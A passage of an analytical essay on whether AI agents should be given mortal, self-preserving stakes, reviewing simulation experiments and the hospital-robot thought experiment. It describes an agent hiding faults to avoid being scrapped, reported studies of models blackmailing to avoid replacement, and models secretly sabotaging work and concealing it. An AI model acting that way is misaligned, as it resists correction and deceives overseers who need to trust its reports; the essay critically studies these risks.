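Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in support of their account because care appeared once the partner's condition became part of the agent's own. But the researchers who ran the experiment built in that link, so it did not arise from the agent's vulnerability. The experiment also did not test whether *D*(self) was needed. An agent driven only by *D*(partner) would have just as much reason to pass food, even with no condition of its own to protect.

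The experiment only partly tested the argument, because the simulation reset whenever either agent went without food for too long. The agent with the food therefore lost little if its partner starved, and neither agent was mortal in Christov-Moore's sense. A better test would make the partner's death permanently end the life of the agent with the food. But that agent might then share its food only to keep itself alive.

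Another of Yoshida and Man's experiments suggests that an agent's own condition can help it understand another's. The agent could not see its partner's energy, only an outward expression of it. It learned what its own expressions meant and used this to interpret its partner's. Among agents that took in their partner's expressions and also had its drive added to their own, those that had learned what expressions meant kept the pair going for 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with 1,100 to 1,200 for those that had not. When the expressions affected only the agent's drive, the gap was smaller, about 2,150 steps against 1,630. But the researchers had given both agents identical expressions, so the same method wouldn't let a robot work out what a patient's grimace means from its own low battery.

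### An agent that can run out of life

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simulated agent that cannot recover from damage. It starts with 350 health points and dies when they run out. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request in a polite or businesslike style, and the agent chooses one of four responses.

| Response | Damage at full health |
|---|---|
| Refuse silently | 0 |
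| Refuse, but appeal for protection | 0.25 |
| Answer, and appeal for protection | 1.75 |
| Answer, and ask for protection in return | 1.75 |

The agent loses about another 4 points to ageing in each encounter unless its partner protects it. All damage grows as the agent's health declines, to nearly double its level at full health. If the chance of protection is *P*, an agent at full health loses an average of 1.75 + 4(1 − *P*) points by answering and 4 by staying silent. Answering is therefore better only if *P* is above about 44 per cent.

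Some agents met partners who usually rewarded an appeal after a polite request and an offer of exchange after a businesslike one. Others met partners with the opposite habits. Within 60 encounters, the agents had learned their partners' pattern and applied it to unfamiliar requests. This let them live about 5 per cent longer than if they had ignored who was speaking and how. Their health affected their choices only slightly. Reducing an agent's expected remaining life from 50 encounters to one shifted about 5 percentage points of probability between responses.

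To find out what lasting damage contributed, Chen and Chen restored some agents' health after every encounter and protected others from damage. The agents without lasting damage still learned which words worked, and choosing the right way to ask raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in every group. When health was restored, the benefit to the agent's body in the next encounter was necessarily exactly zero, because restoring health removes any difference. The agents without lasting damage also pursued an outside score instead of a longer life, so it is unsurprising that health influenced them less.

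The experiment shows that engineers can build an agent whose choices depend on a condition it can permanently lose, but not that such an agent makes better decisions for anyone else. Chen and Chen measured how long the agents lived and whether they obtained protection, not how good their answers were. The agents that used what they had learned about their partners also answered fewer requests, 70 per cent against 77 per cent, and a hospital would have no use for a dosing agent that lived longer by declining to help.

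Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested only one set-up, with scripted partners and a body reduced to a single number. A fixed program also turned each of the agent's four choices into text, so the agent did not compose its own sentences. They propose trying the design in a physical machine next.

### Whether a backup removes the stake

Software is hard to make mortal because someone can usually copy it. If a hospital backs up a robot's memory every night and a lift crushes the robot at noon, only that morning's memories are lost. The hospital can partly reverse the death by taking the time to install the backup in a new body. The robot may still have something to lose, but much less than a person would in the same accident.

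Whether the robot loses anything depends partly on whether it only wants the drugs delivered or wants to go on existing itself, as with the copies of Claude in the home-network story. The hospital could keep the backup secret, and that might make the robot more careful. But permanent death would then be a described loss, because the hospital could still restore the robot.

Engineers could also give the robot a stake by keeping no backups, or by tying what it has learned to one piece of hardware, an approach known as *mortal computation*. But the hospital then could not restore a faulty robot to its state before the fault appeared, or test a copy on invented patients before letting the original near real ones.

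### Resisting shutdown and hiding faults

DeBardeleben's main objection to giving agents a strong interest in their own survival is that they might resist shutdown or conceal defects. DeBardeleben warns that trying to recreate punishment could then turn "a delegation problem into an evasion problem". Permanent shutdown is a terminal state, so an agent designed to avoid terminal states might resist it.

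Suppose the robot notices that it has been misreading patients' weights, and knows that the hospital scraps faulty robots. If it reports the fault, it loses everything it has, *V*. If it hides the fault and is caught with probability *p*, its expected loss is *pV*, which is less than *V* whenever *p* is below 1. A harsher penalty can't change this, because the robot has nothing more to lose. The hospital could promise to repair any robot that reports its own faults, but it would have to keep that promise even when scrapping the robot was safer for patients.

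Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent motivated to persist might resist correction, but argue that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that an agent used to irreversible losses would avoid drastic gambles. But a loss that is irreversible for others may not be irreversible for the agent. A robot caring for a patient would still have most of its options if the patient died but none if it were shut down, so its caution would protect the robot better than the patient.

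Language models without bodies have harmed people in simulations to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes tests of 16 models in fictional companies. When a better model with the same goals was due to replace the model being tested, 12 of the 16 used blackmail in at least one of 100 runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 86. None used blackmail when there was no threat to the model and no conflict over goals. The scenarios left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use.

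These results don't establish that the models wanted to survive. Some reasoned that their removal would be bad for the company, and others distrusted what they had read about their replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives. In a different test, with a conflict over goals but no threat of replacement, every model leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. Agents can therefore do harm without any interest in self-preservation, but giving them that interest would add a motive.

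Newer models do better on the original tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. This training did not give the models anything to lose. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reported simulations in which newer models helped a user conceal fraud and secretly altered work they objected to.

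### The dilemma about suffering

Even if engineers could make a mortal agent safe, they would have to ask whether it could suffer. If it can't, damage to its body may not matter to it, and on the constitutive reading, bodily stakes require that harm matter to whoever is choosing. Sparrow would also deny that anyone could punish a robot that can't suffer. If it can suffer, it is a moral patient, and its designers need a justification for creating a being that suffers to make others safer.

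People do create beings that will suffer, since every child will. But parents don't usually have children to make use of the children's suffering, and they hope the child's life will be good for the child. A defender of mortal agents could say something similar, especially if engineers followed Man and Damasio's rule that the robot should feel good. A robot that was comfortable nearly all the time might have a life worth living, and if the threat of damage worked, it would seldom have to be carried out. Living under the threat could still be frightening, and the hospital could no longer scrap the robot just because a better model had come out.

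The defender would also have to show that no harmless method works just as well. This would be difficult because Waymo's cars already have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, without any known capacity to suffer. Suffering might not even make an agent more careful. When researchers added a pain-like state to language models, the models became more willing to do harm.

AI companies already disagree about whether to protect the welfare of their current models. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases, so users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Given that uncertainty, the ban is a reasonable precaution, because most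 users lose nothing by it if the models feel nothing.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

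Some evidence supports his worry. Lynch and colleagues placed twelve models in a simulated research project that raised concerns about AI welfare. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other models also interfered in some runs, but told the team in all but one of those runs. Concern about AI welfare can evidently lead a model to override the people in charge. But the results give little reason to blame Anthropic's policies, because none of the Claude models hid its interference. The scenario's records also showed that the agent had already objected to the project, which may have encouraged it to act. A company could take model welfare seriously and still train its models to object openly and accept the decision.

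Suleyman and Anthropic would both have reasons to oppose building a robot that fears death. If Suleyman is right about control, the robot's concern for itself would make it harder to correct. Giving the robot this fear might also harm it, if Anthropic is right to be uncertain about moral status.

One reply to the dilemma is that an agent could have a *functional stake*, meaning a condition it can lose and acts to protect, without feeling anything. Chen and Chen's agent already has one, since its health affects its choices and we don't have to assume that it suffers. On the performance reading, a functional stake would be enough if it made the agent decide better. It would not make the agent answerable, because the deterioration of a robot's skin doesn't explain to a patient why the dose was wrong.

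The reply also avoids the moral problem only if welfare requires experience. On a desire-based account, an agent that persistently tries to preserve its condition may be worse off when it fails, whether or not it feels the failure. The safety problem remains either way, because an agent doesn't need feelings to resist shutdown. A hospital that only wants safer doses could avoid much of this difficulty by using an agent built to protect the patient's condition instead of its own. Engineers would still have to define that condition well, but they would have to do that anyway before making the robot's skin depend on it.
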